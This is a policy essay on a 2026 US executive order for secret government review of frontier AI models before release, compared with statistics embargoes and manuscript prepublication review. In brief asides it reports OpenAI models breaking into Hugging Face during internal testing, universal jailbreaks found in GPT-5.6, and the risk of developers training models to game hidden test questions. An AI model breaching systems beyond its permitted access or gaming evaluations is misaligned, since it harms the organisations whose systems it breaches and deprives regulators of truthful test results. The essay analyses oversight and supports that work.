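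The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public information about the tests, and that some frontier developers had not signed one. The James Madison Institute still preferred the agreements to a formal checkpoint, warning that a checkpoint would become "a tool of political power" under some later administration. It cited a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for companies to show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. Officials would use the time to identify threats and organise a response, and Congress would not need to pass a law.

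By then Mythos Preview had led officials to consider stronger measures. One plan would have required the Pentagon to test the safety of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Later in May, a draft executive order would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before its release. President Trump declined to sign it because he thought it regulated too much. Accounts differ on whether the draft would have required companies to take part. By one account, participation was already voluntary, and the main change in the final order was to cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

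### What the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its early-access section concerns computer security. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

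Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The steps in the order are as follows.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Designating a model | The NSA director | None |
| Giving the government access | The developer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government together | None |
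| Ending the partners' early access | Not stated | None |
| Releasing the model to the public | Not stated | None |

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over 30 days to release it publicly.

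This sequence is a problem for defenders outside the government, who can't use the model while officials examine it. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and then given only the government access for 30 days, OpenAI would have started selling GPT-5.5, which did nearly as well on the hardest British test, before Anthropic's partners could start work. The 90 days in the draft would have made this worse. But the period is a maximum, and officials could finish sooner or let partners start while tests continued.

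The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify every risk. For some risks 30 days should be ample, since British testers often found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. A bigger gap is that the order doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. It gives officials no power to extend the review and doesn't require the developer to fix what they find.

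Testing a model's abilities avoids one weakness of rules based on how much computing power a company used to train it. Tech Policy Press notes that developers can stay just under such a limit, and that later training using little computing power can add abilities without crossing it. Later training is also a problem for ability tests, because a model may pass the ability threshold after officials have examined it. The order has no provision for retesting an updated model.

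The order does not name CAISI, and NIST is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult. The NSA knows more than most agencies about how real attackers work, which is a good reason to give it a large role. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for the models it examines. Rep. Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

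### How far the disclaimer goes

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

The disclaimer gives companies less protection than it seems to. It limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A further clause says the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company that felt forced to take part could not sue merely because the order calls the process voluntary.

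According to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026), OpenAI agreed to follow the order the week Trump signed it. It agreed before the action against Anthropic, so fear of export controls can't explain its initial agreement.

The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order, the action against Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing, although no single step does. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The label fits June, when officials decided who could use two companies' best models. It is harder to apply after August, because the public doesn't know what officials have asked for since then.

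### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with help from the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute them. The White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures for flaws received or repaired.

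Coordination could save work. For example, a shared record might have prevented some of the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger. The larger problem in Project Glasswing was a shortage of people to check and repair what the models found, and the order does less to address that. It tells officials to look for existing grant money for people who develop AI tools to *detect* flaws. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

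Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to fix first.

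Companies may hesitate to contribute to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that a bank reporting its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The worry is understandable because the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, also contains a bank regulator.

Gold Eagle would also hold a central list of unrepaired flaws that a spy could steal, a risk that Europe's security experts feared when they objected to the Cyber Resilience Act. The NSA helped to form the clearinghouse, and nothing in the order stops the agency from using a reported flaw for its own operations. The order doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government weighs such uses against the public's safety. There is no evidence that the agency has misused a report, and unlike China's rule,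 the American scheme doesn't force companies to report flaws.

### What is known of the framework

On Monday 3 August the White House said that officials had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day officials went through the final version with companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to it, Nolan reports. They did not publish it. People who attended or heard about the meetings described some of its contents to Axios:

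- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks.
- Companies should submit a model that is close to its release version.
- Reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Companies may know more about the secret threshold than the sources described, because the order lets officials share their assessments. A developer can also ask the government whether a model under development is covered. That helps a company with a nearly finished model, but not one trying to set a launch date a year ahead.

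It's also unclear whose access the framework limits. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who would then have to stop or reduce their use of the model while officials tested it. The sentence could also refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders when the government has access. The difference matters because OpenAI and its rivals use unreleased models in their own research, and losing one for a month would hurt them far more than making customers wait a month.

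Because the government asks for models close to release, officials test roughly what the public will get. But they see a dangerous model late, when the company has finished most of the work and may already have promised the model to customers, and when its staff may have been using it for months. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested inside the company, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The AI Now Institute adds that, based on the leaked evidence, the framework seems to leave many of the main concerns about AI safety unaddressed.

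Sharing the review among several offices could prolong June's confusion about who was in charge. A developer needs to know which office can tell it that the review is over, and the leaked accounts don't identify one.

### The autumn releases

CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it ruled out sharing them with foreign governments. The public therefore has to judge how the framework is used from what companies disclose, and companies have disclosed little.

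GPT-6 Astra was an obvious candidate for designation, because OpenAI rated the model's hacking abilities "Critical". On 7 August, three days after the White House meeting, a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published that day, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing the model. Axios reported that companies still had basic questions about the framework, including how to approach the government and how long a review would take.

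OpenAI gave Astra to its first outside organisations on 3 September, 27 days after making that promise. The gap is consistent with a review of up to 30 days, but also with no formal review. OpenAI's account of its preparations, published two days before the launch, attributes the delay to the company's own safety rules. Neither that account nor OpenAI's safety summary from the day of the release mentions the executive order. Officials may still have tested Astra. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the NSA director designated the model, what any tests found or whether officials helped choose the first recipients.

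There appears to be no public account of how officials applied the framework to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic promised early access when it restored Fable 5, so officials may well have seen Fable 5.2 before customers did. That would show that Anthropic kept its promise, but not what the framework required or whether it worked.

The Astra delay shouldn't count as a success for the framework, because OpenAI had sufficient reason of its own to wait and announced the delay before companies knew how the government's process would work.

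### Who chooses the trusted partners

Under the order, a developer can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners beyond those aims and doesn't specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

Officials had a strong say in the earlier cases. In April the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve about 70 more organisations. In June officials approved the first users of GPT-5.6 and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that both groups got access on the same day.

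There are good reasons for officials to take part. Anthropic could not have known everything intelligence agencies know about a foreign telecommunications company, for example, and officials objected to one recipient of Mythos on such grounds. Officials may also know which hospitals or power companies would be most dangerous to leave exposed. The order also directs CISA to help provide security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which a developer choosing among its own customers would probably overlook.

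But early access is valuable even to an organisation that repairs nothing, and secret selection makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. In one, officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refuse its Democratic counterpart. In the other, a president restricts one company's model while allowing a competitor in which his family has invested to release its own. No report suggests that either has happened, but because the criteria and recipients are secret, the public might not learn of such a case until after the election or the sale.

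Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't respond. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their general release, so a rule against sharing with foreign governments could remove a tester that has found and published serious problems.

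The US government buys frontier models as well as reviewing them. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a model during the review, but those limits are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't check whether the NSA may use a submitted model to find flaws in foreign systems, or whether it may keep those flaws secret.

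### The case for secrecy

The White House gave little justification for withholding the framework. An official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

There are better arguments for keeping parts of the framework secret. If developers had the exact test questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them without changing how dangerous it was. Attackers could learn from the questions which methods worry the NSA most. A public list of partners would help thieves choose a target, as it would have with Project Glasswing.

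These arguments support hiding test questions, some results and perhaps the partners' names, but not who runs the review, when it ends, how a company can object or what kinds of organisation may become partners. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. The government already publishes the charter for deciding whether to disclose software flaws its agencies find, while keeping the individual flaws secret. It could treat the framework the same way.

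Critics of the secrecy have different politics but want much the same information. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable AI rules, wrote that "it doesn't work" if only technology companies know the rulebook. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any result. It added that outsiders can't use a hidden evaluation to tell whether a later failure came from poor implementation or from a problem nobody could have foreseen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

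The administration may also have limited what CAISI makes public. In June the White House told the centre to stop publishing reports on advanced models and to send its results through internal channels, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both reports come from minor outlets, and CAISI did publish its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models, or officials made an exception. If it did cover American models, government policy may explain why CAISI said nothing about GPT-5.6.

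Several senators wrote to the administration in the summer asking for important details of the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. Two months after finishing the framework, the administration had not published it. Members of Congress have to rely on leaks or private briefings to find out whether the process delays dangerous models or only the models of companies out of favour with the administration.

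### Rival developers and open-weight models

The companies that commented on the draft could object to terms that would hurt them, and they learned early how officials were thinking. Companies outside the meeting didn't know the terms or whether their next model would be covered. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers also fear customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

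Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, which would spare them a delay of 30 days or more and could help those trying to catch up. Whether the framework favours large firms overall depends on whether customers value a government review more than getting a model early, and there isn't yet evidence on that. The risk of regulatory capture is clearer, because three competitors helped write rules that the rest of the industry can't read.

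The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. The order makes no such distinction, so officials must have added it between June and August. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a prominent supporter of open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the meeting with companies, which Nvidia staff attended. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but officials also had their own reasons for the exclusion, because restrictions on American open models could send more users to Chinese ones.

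The exclusion looks backwards on security grounds, because the case for examining a model before its public release is strongest when nobody can undo that release.

The exclusion probably matters little for now. The open-weight models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which were unlikely to join a voluntary American review. CAISI can test those models after their release without anyone's permission. American open-weight models mostly trail the best closed ones by months, so defenders have already had time to use closed models of similar ability. The exclusion would matter much more if an American company published the weights of a model that led the field in hacking, because the framework, as reported, would let the company do so without any government review.

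Keeping a copy of a covered model in a federal system gives thieves another place to attack, and the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models and threats could make these systems a target. Secure storage and access logs are sensible precautions, but logs help mainly after a theft has begun. Someone who stole a complete closed model from the government could run it without the developer's monitoring, much as they could run an open-weight model. Officials could reduce this risk by testing models on the developer's computers whenever the tests don't need classified data.

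## Embargoes on market-moving economic statistics

Governments also time the release of economic statistics, under public rules. Figures on jobs, prices and growth can move share prices and exchange rates within seconds, so statistical agencies keep them secret until an exact time. Economists can check market prices for signs of a leak, which makes this the best-measured of the older practices.

### The American rules

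The US rules grew out of a political dispute. In 1971 Labor Secretary James Hodgson twice described the jobs figures more favourably than the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had, then cancelled the bureau's press briefings, as The American Prospect recounts. A congressional investigation followed and led to Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which now covers about three dozen statistical series.

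The current rules mostly follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). Each agency announces the date and time of every release before the year begins. It may change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and must explain why as soon as it knows the change is unavoidable. It should also publish within 22 working days of the end of the period the figures describe, partly because finished figures are easier to keep secret for a short time.

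The president gets the figures early, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Anyone else with early access must first agree to security conditions, and an embargoed copy may go out no more than 30 minutes before publication. White House economic officials receive the monthly jobs report on Thursday afternoon, sign confidentiality agreements and write a summary for the president, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data*. The public gets the report at 8:30 the next morning.

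Government employees, other than the agency's own technical staff, must also wait before commenting publicly, so that people see the figures before hearing a political interpretation. The wait was originally an hour, but the Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) cut it to 30 minutes because news now travels faster. Nobody who commented on an earlier proposal wanted to abolish the wait.

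Journalists used to get early access too, in a lock-up. They read the figures in a closed room, usually for 30 minutes, and could send their stories only when officials opened the communication lines at the release time. The Labor Department built a facility for this in 1988. The lock-up was meant to help journalists report accurately, but some news organisations also used the half-hour to prepare high-speed data feeds that they sold to traders. These traders got the numbers slightly before people who had to download them from the department's website.

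The department closed the lock-up in March 2020 because of the pandemic and made the closure permanent that June. In *Announcing Discontinuation of the DOL Lock-Up Facility for Participating News Media Organizations* (2020), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that journalists had still produced accurate stories within minutes. The early access had therefore given traders an advantage for years, and by the end it did little for the public.

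### Trading before US announcements

In *Can information be locked up?*, Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016) looked for leaks from lock-ups. They studied trading around the Federal Reserve's scheduled interest-rate announcements from 1997 to 2013, including trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They compared order imbalance, the difference between buying and selling, with the surprise in the announcement that followed.

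During the embargo, when reporters had the decision but the public did not, traders tended to trade in the direction that later proved profitable, which they had not done just before the embargo began. Skilled forecasters could have traded at either time, so this pattern suggests a leak from the lock-up. The evidence on how much the traders earned is much weaker. In a 2014 version of the paper, Bernile and colleagues estimated the profits at between $4.5 million and $210.5 million.

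"Can Information Be Locked Up?" found evidence of informed trading during the embargoes before Federal Reserve policy announcements, but none during the lock-ups for the jobs, producer-price and GDP figures. Reporters in those lock-ups had just as much to gain from a leak, so a lock-up evidently can prevent leaks.

*Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2019) examined how 30 kinds of announcement affected the prices of futures on shares and government bonds. Twenty of the 30 moved markets. For nine of those, about 30 minutes before the official release, prices began to drift in the direction the news later pushed them. This early drift made up about 40% of the total price change.

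The drift was stronger for announcements with less secure release procedures, which suggests leaks. But announcements differ in other ways, and some may be easier to predict. To separate the two explanations, researchers needed a case in which the procedure changed but the statistics stayed the same.

### Britain ends ministers' early access

Until 2017, British ministers, their advisers and other officials received some statistics 24 hours before publication. Ten or eleven people saw the GDP figures early from 2006 to 2009, rising to 39 in 2011 and about 50 by 2015. More than 100 people had early access to some statistics.

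In June 2017, after reports of suspicious market movements, the national statistician, John Pullinger, announced that the Office for National Statistics would end early access to its statistics on 1 July. He wrote that early access was undermining trust, according to Research Professional News (2017). The Bank of England ended early access to its statistics later that month. Exceptions remained for people who needed a figure early to make a decision in the public interest, such as a few Bank of England staff when inflation data were due shortly before an interest-rate decision.

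*Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) compared pound-dollar futures prices before and after the July 2017 change, using data from 2012 to 2019. It measured each surprise as the gap between the published figure and the median forecast. Four of the official statistics moved the exchange rate. Before the change, the exchange rate began to drift about half an hour before the release of three of them (consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales), and this drift made up about 42% of the total movement.

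After the change, the drift shrank significantly. The market also reacted more strongly at release and took longer to settle, as one would expect if fewer traders already knew the news.

This is the strongest evidence that early access for officials leads to informed trading, because the statistics stayed the same. But it compares two periods, and the pound was unusual in both, with the vote to leave the European Union in the first and most of the negotiations in the second. The timing is also slightly odd, since officials had the figures for a whole day but the drift began only in the last half-hour. Someone with a leaked figure might wait that long to avoid attention or losses from unrelated news.

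Other governments have been slower to act. In December 2017, Germany stopped giving journalists figures before publication, according to Royal Holloway, the university where Sancetta works. Several countries, including the United States, Canada, France and Australia, still brief officials in advance.

### What a drift can prove

A consistent drift shows that some traders had information that was not yet in the price, but not who they were or whether they broke a rule. They might have received a leak, bought private data that track the official figure (such as satellite images), or analysed public information better than other traders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes research in which a predictor built only from public information helped explain the drift.

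A single burst of suspicious trading is even weaker evidence of a leak. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that trading surged in the minutes before the US inflation report for November 2022, but that officials found no evidence of a leak or a hack. A quiet market does not prove that the figure stayed secret either, because a person who learns it early may trade too little to move the price, or may not trade at all.

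### Disclosures by presidents and by accident

Some early disclosures can be identified without statistical analysis. At 7:21 a.m. on 1 June 2018, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was "looking forward to seeing the employment numbers at 8:30 this morning". He gave no figure, but presidents see the report in advance, so traders could take his enthusiasm as a sign of good news. Goodman writes in *Locked-Up Journalists. Espionage* that bond yields moved in response, but The American Prospect considers the effect on markets insignificant.

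At 8:20 p.m. on 8 January 2026, about 12 hours before the December jobs report, Trump posted a chart whose totals included the unpublished figures. The White House called the disclosure inadvertent and began reviewing its procedures. Trump explained, "When people give me things, I post them." An investment adviser told CBS News that he saw no evident change in trading, perhaps because the chart left out the unemployment rate and other figures that investors watch.

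An anonymous former BLS employee told The American Prospect that the bureau's acting head afterward threatened to end the White House's early access if the mistake happened again. According to the former employee, the two sides then agreed that it had happened because only the first page of the briefing had an embargo label, and that every page would have one from then on. The former employee is the only source for this account, and the bureau did not comment.

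Six weeks later, on 20 February, Trump posted that Democrats had cost the country "at least two points in GDP", more than half an hour before the release of weak growth figures, according to Reuters' *Trump nodded to low GDP numbers in social post* (2026). Better labels evidently hadn't prevented early disclosure. It can bring fines or prison, but Erica Groshen, a former head of the BLS, told CBS News that offenders have usually been punished lightly. The bureau's main sanction against a president is to stop briefing him. That would take some courage from an acting official whose predecessor Trump had fired.

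Ordinary mistakes have also given some people figures before others. On 15 May 2024, a contractor started a file transfer at 7:58 a.m. instead of 8:00. New software then bypassed a block meant to stop it, and the inflation report appeared online 31 minutes early. Visitors using 72 internet providers opened it. A BLS employee noticed at 8:19, but the commissioner did not hear until about 8:55, after the official release. That August, a revision to the jobs figures appeared on the website 34 minutes late, and in the meantime staff gave the numbers to people who phoned or emailed.

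These details come from *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, which found that the bureau had since fixed most of the problems. For example, staff now wait for an "all clear" before answering questions, and the servers block publication before 8:30. The bureau had these problems after decades of releasing monthly figures, so officials who review AI models, who have had a few months of practice, can expect to make mistakes too.

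### A timetable for models

The release calendar is useful mainly because it stops officials from choosing when to publish statistics. A president who dislikes the October jobs figures can't have them held until after the November election unless someone announces and explains the change. Officials who review AI models are under no such requirement. In June 2026 they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and they announced neither the request nor an end date.

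Nobody could publish a calendar of model releases a year ahead, because companies often don't know when a model will be ready. Google, for example, missed its June launch of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Officials could instead begin the review period when a company submits a finished model, publish the length of that period in advance, and explain any extension on the day they decide on it. The American order does part of this by limiting the government's own access to 30 days.

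A fixed review period for models would limit officials' discretion less than the statistical calendar does. The BLS publishes the jobs figures whether they are good or bad, so no one can infer the content from the date. A model review is useful only if a bad result can change something. An extension is therefore news, since it suggests that the testers found a problem. If officials tell the company and its partners privately, those people can trade on it, whereas a public notice reaches everyone at once.

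The British case also supports giving fewer people access for less time. The comparison with models is weaker here, because the secrets serve different purposes and must be kept for different lengths of time. A jobs report has to stay secret for less than a day after the White House gets it, while a model review lasts for weeks, so procedures that protect the report may fail for a model. With the leak formula used earlier and the same invented risk of 2% a day, the chance of a leak is about 2% over one day and about 45% over 30 days.

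Ministers got statistics early mostly to prepare their comments, and the public lost little when that access ended. Defenders, however, use early access to a model to repair software. Cutting Project Glasswing from 200 organisations to 20 would have reduced the risk of a leak but left many of the repairs undone.

The lesson applies better to people who only want to be informed. A tester needs the model, and a software maker needs either the model or its findings. But a minister or a White House aide seldom needs more than a summary, and often doesn't need that until the day of the decision. The British exception for people who must act on a figure would be a reasonable rule for these officials too.

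Leaks from a model review would also be harder to detect. Economists could study the British lists because the same kinds of figures came out every month for years, and each could be compared with a forecast. Frontier models come out irregularly, and a hacker's use of a partner's login would not show up in the price of the pound.

### Betting on release dates

A launch date is much easier to leak than the model itself, and people can already make money from knowing it early. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, users can bet on whether an AI launch will happen by a given day. WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on such markets. OpenAI did not reveal what the employee had bet on. WIRED also described an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales that flagged dozens of suspicious bets on events at OpenAI,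 including some on product launch dates.

The analysis was based on signs such as new accounts placing large, winning bets. It has the same weakness as the studies of price drift, because a lucky or well-informed outsider can look like an insider. The dismissal is better evidence because the company investigated its own employee.

No government official appears to have faced a similar accusation over an AI model, but official secrets do seem to reach prediction markets. In *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, Landymore (2026) describes insider trading on the site as rampant and argues that it broadcasts military information to the world. A well-informed bet shifts the public odds, which reveals part of the secret. By June the prediction markets were trying to curb the practice, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

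There is more money to be made in shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) argues that investors have priced chip suppliers, data-centre builders and cloud companies on the assumption that new models will arrive on schedule. The article is investment commentary with no measurements, and it concedes that markets have so far paid little attention to worries about AI safety. A two-week delay might barely move a large company's share price, but an order to withdraw a model indefinitely could move it more.

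The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how people could get a chance to trade on advance knowledge. By Anthropic's account, officials made their demand three hours before the US stock market closed for the weekend, and users lost access only that night. Until the close, anyone who knew of the demand could have sold shares in Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, to people who did not. Several companies had already called officials about the model, so quite a few people probably knew that something might happen. There is no evidence that anyone traded on this knowledge.

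Officials and politicians could also use early knowledge in ways that leave no trade for investigators to find. An official could tell a favoured company when its rival will launch, so that the company can announce its own model the day before or offer customers a discount. A politician could arrange to take credit for an approval, or hint at one early, as Trump did with the jobs figures.

US law already bars federal employees from trading shares on confidential information from their work. The leaked terms of the American framework include logs of who uses a model under review, but those logs wouldn't show who heard the launch date in a meeting. Officials could borrow the BLS's approach by listing everyone who knows the date, having each of them sign an agreement not to disclose it or bet on it, and saying nothing about it until the company announces it.

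## Review of former officials' manuscripts

People who work with US intelligence also sign secrecy agreements, which can bind them for life. Before they publish anything about their work, they must submit the text for prepublication review, in which officials remove what the author may not disclose. This is similar to testing an AI model, because the reviewers look for dangers in finished work that its owner wants to release. A court case over a book by John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, showed how officials can prolong a review without telling the author.

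### Who must submit, and what reviewers may remove

The duty to submit manuscripts rests mainly on contracts. Employees who need classified information sign Standard Form 312, promising not to disclose it without permission. Those who need the most closely guarded intelligence also sign Form 4414, which requires them to submit any later writing that might draw on it, including novels. Some agencies' rules also cover people who never had access to classified information. In 1983 the Defense Department required 111,167 people to submit their writing for review for life. By 2019 it required this of all 2.9 million of its employees, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019), filed by five former government employees challenging the system.

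*Edgar v. Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021), an appeals court ruling, describes four agencies' rules for reviewing manuscripts. The CIA may remove only classified information, while the Defense Department may also remove unclassified details that could together reveal a secret. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, aim to finish within 30 days, and the NSA within 25. The Defense Department asks authors to submit a book at least 30 working days before publication. These are only targets, and each agency can send a manuscript to other agencies with an interest in it. An author who disagrees with a decision can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

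### Snepp and Edgar

The Supreme Court approved the system in 1980, in a case about Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The book contained unclassified information, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Snepp v. United States*, but the Court still awarded the government all his proceeds.

The justices held that the government has a compelling interest in keeping secrets and in appearing able to keep them, and that Snepp's agreement was a reasonable way to protect that interest. They added that an agency understands better than one author which details might expose a source. An author can therefore lose all of a book's earnings for skipping the review, even if the book contains no secrets. The Court addressed the free-speech objection in a footnote and heard no oral argument.

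Four of the five people who sued in 2019 had waited months for a review:

| Author | Time under review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timothy Edgar | 3 months, 2016–17 | Moved publication from spring to autumn |
| Richard Immerman | 10 months, 2013, including appeals | Won back about 80% of the text that reviewers had cut |
| Mark Fallon | Nearly 8 months, 2017 | Missed his March publication date |
| Melvin Goodman | 11 months, 2017 | His publisher threatened to cancel the contract |

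Most of Fallon's wait came from referrals to other agencies. The Defense Department's own reviewers finished in a week, but the other agencies took more than seven months, and the official in charge would not tell him which ones. His book was about the torture of prisoners under President George W. Bush, and he had wanted it to contribute to a debate on the subject at the start of Trump's first term.

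The appeals court ruled for the agencies in June 2021. Judge Niemeyer, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the former officials had given up their right to object to review when they voluntarily signed the agreements. Agencies had to collect a wide range of texts to catch the few that contained secrets. Even a fact already in the newspapers could do harm if a former official appeared to confirm it.

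The court noted that the agencies had target times for reviews and held that a few slow ones did not make the whole system unconstitutional. It did not decide whether those reviews had taken too long. An author can still challenge a particular delay, but the book may lose much of its audience before a court rules. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. The institute, at Columbia University, and the American Civil Liberties Union represented the authors.

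### Longer queues

The CIA received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015, according to a draft report by its inspector general that the plaintiffs' complaint quotes. In 1983 the head of its review board told Congress that the average review took 13 days. By the time of the inspector general's draft, the agency expected the review of a book to take more than a year. The 13-day average includes shorter texts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that reviews of books became much slower.

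Overwork among reviewers may explain many delays. It also makes a deliberate delay harder to detect, since an author whose book spends eleven months in review can't easily tell whether officials disliked it or were busy. In 2012 the CIA opened an internal investigation into whether its reviewers were suppressing criticism of the agency. By 2019 it had not published the findings.

### John Bolton's book

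Bolton left the White House in September 2019. On 30 December he submitted a manuscript of more than 500 pages to the National Security Council (NSC), whose staff he had directed. Ellen Knight, a career official with no connection to the Knight Institute, led the review. Her account of the review appears in a letter her lawyer sent to both sides in *United States v. John Bolton* (Wainstein, 2020).

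Bolton's lawyer believed that the manuscript contained no classified information, but Knight and a colleague had concerns about hundreds of passages. They worked through these with Bolton over four months, including four meetings that totaled 14 hours. His lawyer also asked them to review the chapter on Ukraine first, so that the public could read it during Trump's impeachment trial over his dealings with that country. Michael Ellis, a political appointee in the NSC's legal office, told Knight to delay her reply. The manuscript needed so much work that the chapter might have missed the trial anyway.

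On 27 April 2020 Knight concluded that the book no longer contained classified information. Another specialist, who had 20 years' experience and had taken no part in the review, read it and agreed. Knight told the NSC's lawyers the next day that she was ready to clear it. They told her to wait, and when she asked why, they said they were busy with the COVID-19 pandemic. Bolton asked about the clearance letter about six times in nine days. On the lawyers' instructions, Knight replied that the process was "ongoing".

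Robert O'Brien, Bolton's successor, had meanwhile read the manuscript and decided that Knight was wrong. He asked Ellis, who by then had a different post at the NSC, to review it again. Ellis worked on it from 2 May to 9 June and marked hundreds of passages as classified. He had never before had authority to classify information, and he received the required training on 10 June, the day after he finished. Knight learned of Ellis's review only that evening.

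On 8 June the NSC's chief lawyer told Bolton that his book still contained classified information. By then Bolton had sent the final text to his publisher without written permission and without telling the government. The government sued on 16 June and asked the next day for an emergency order to stop publication, according to *United States v. Bolton* (2020) by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

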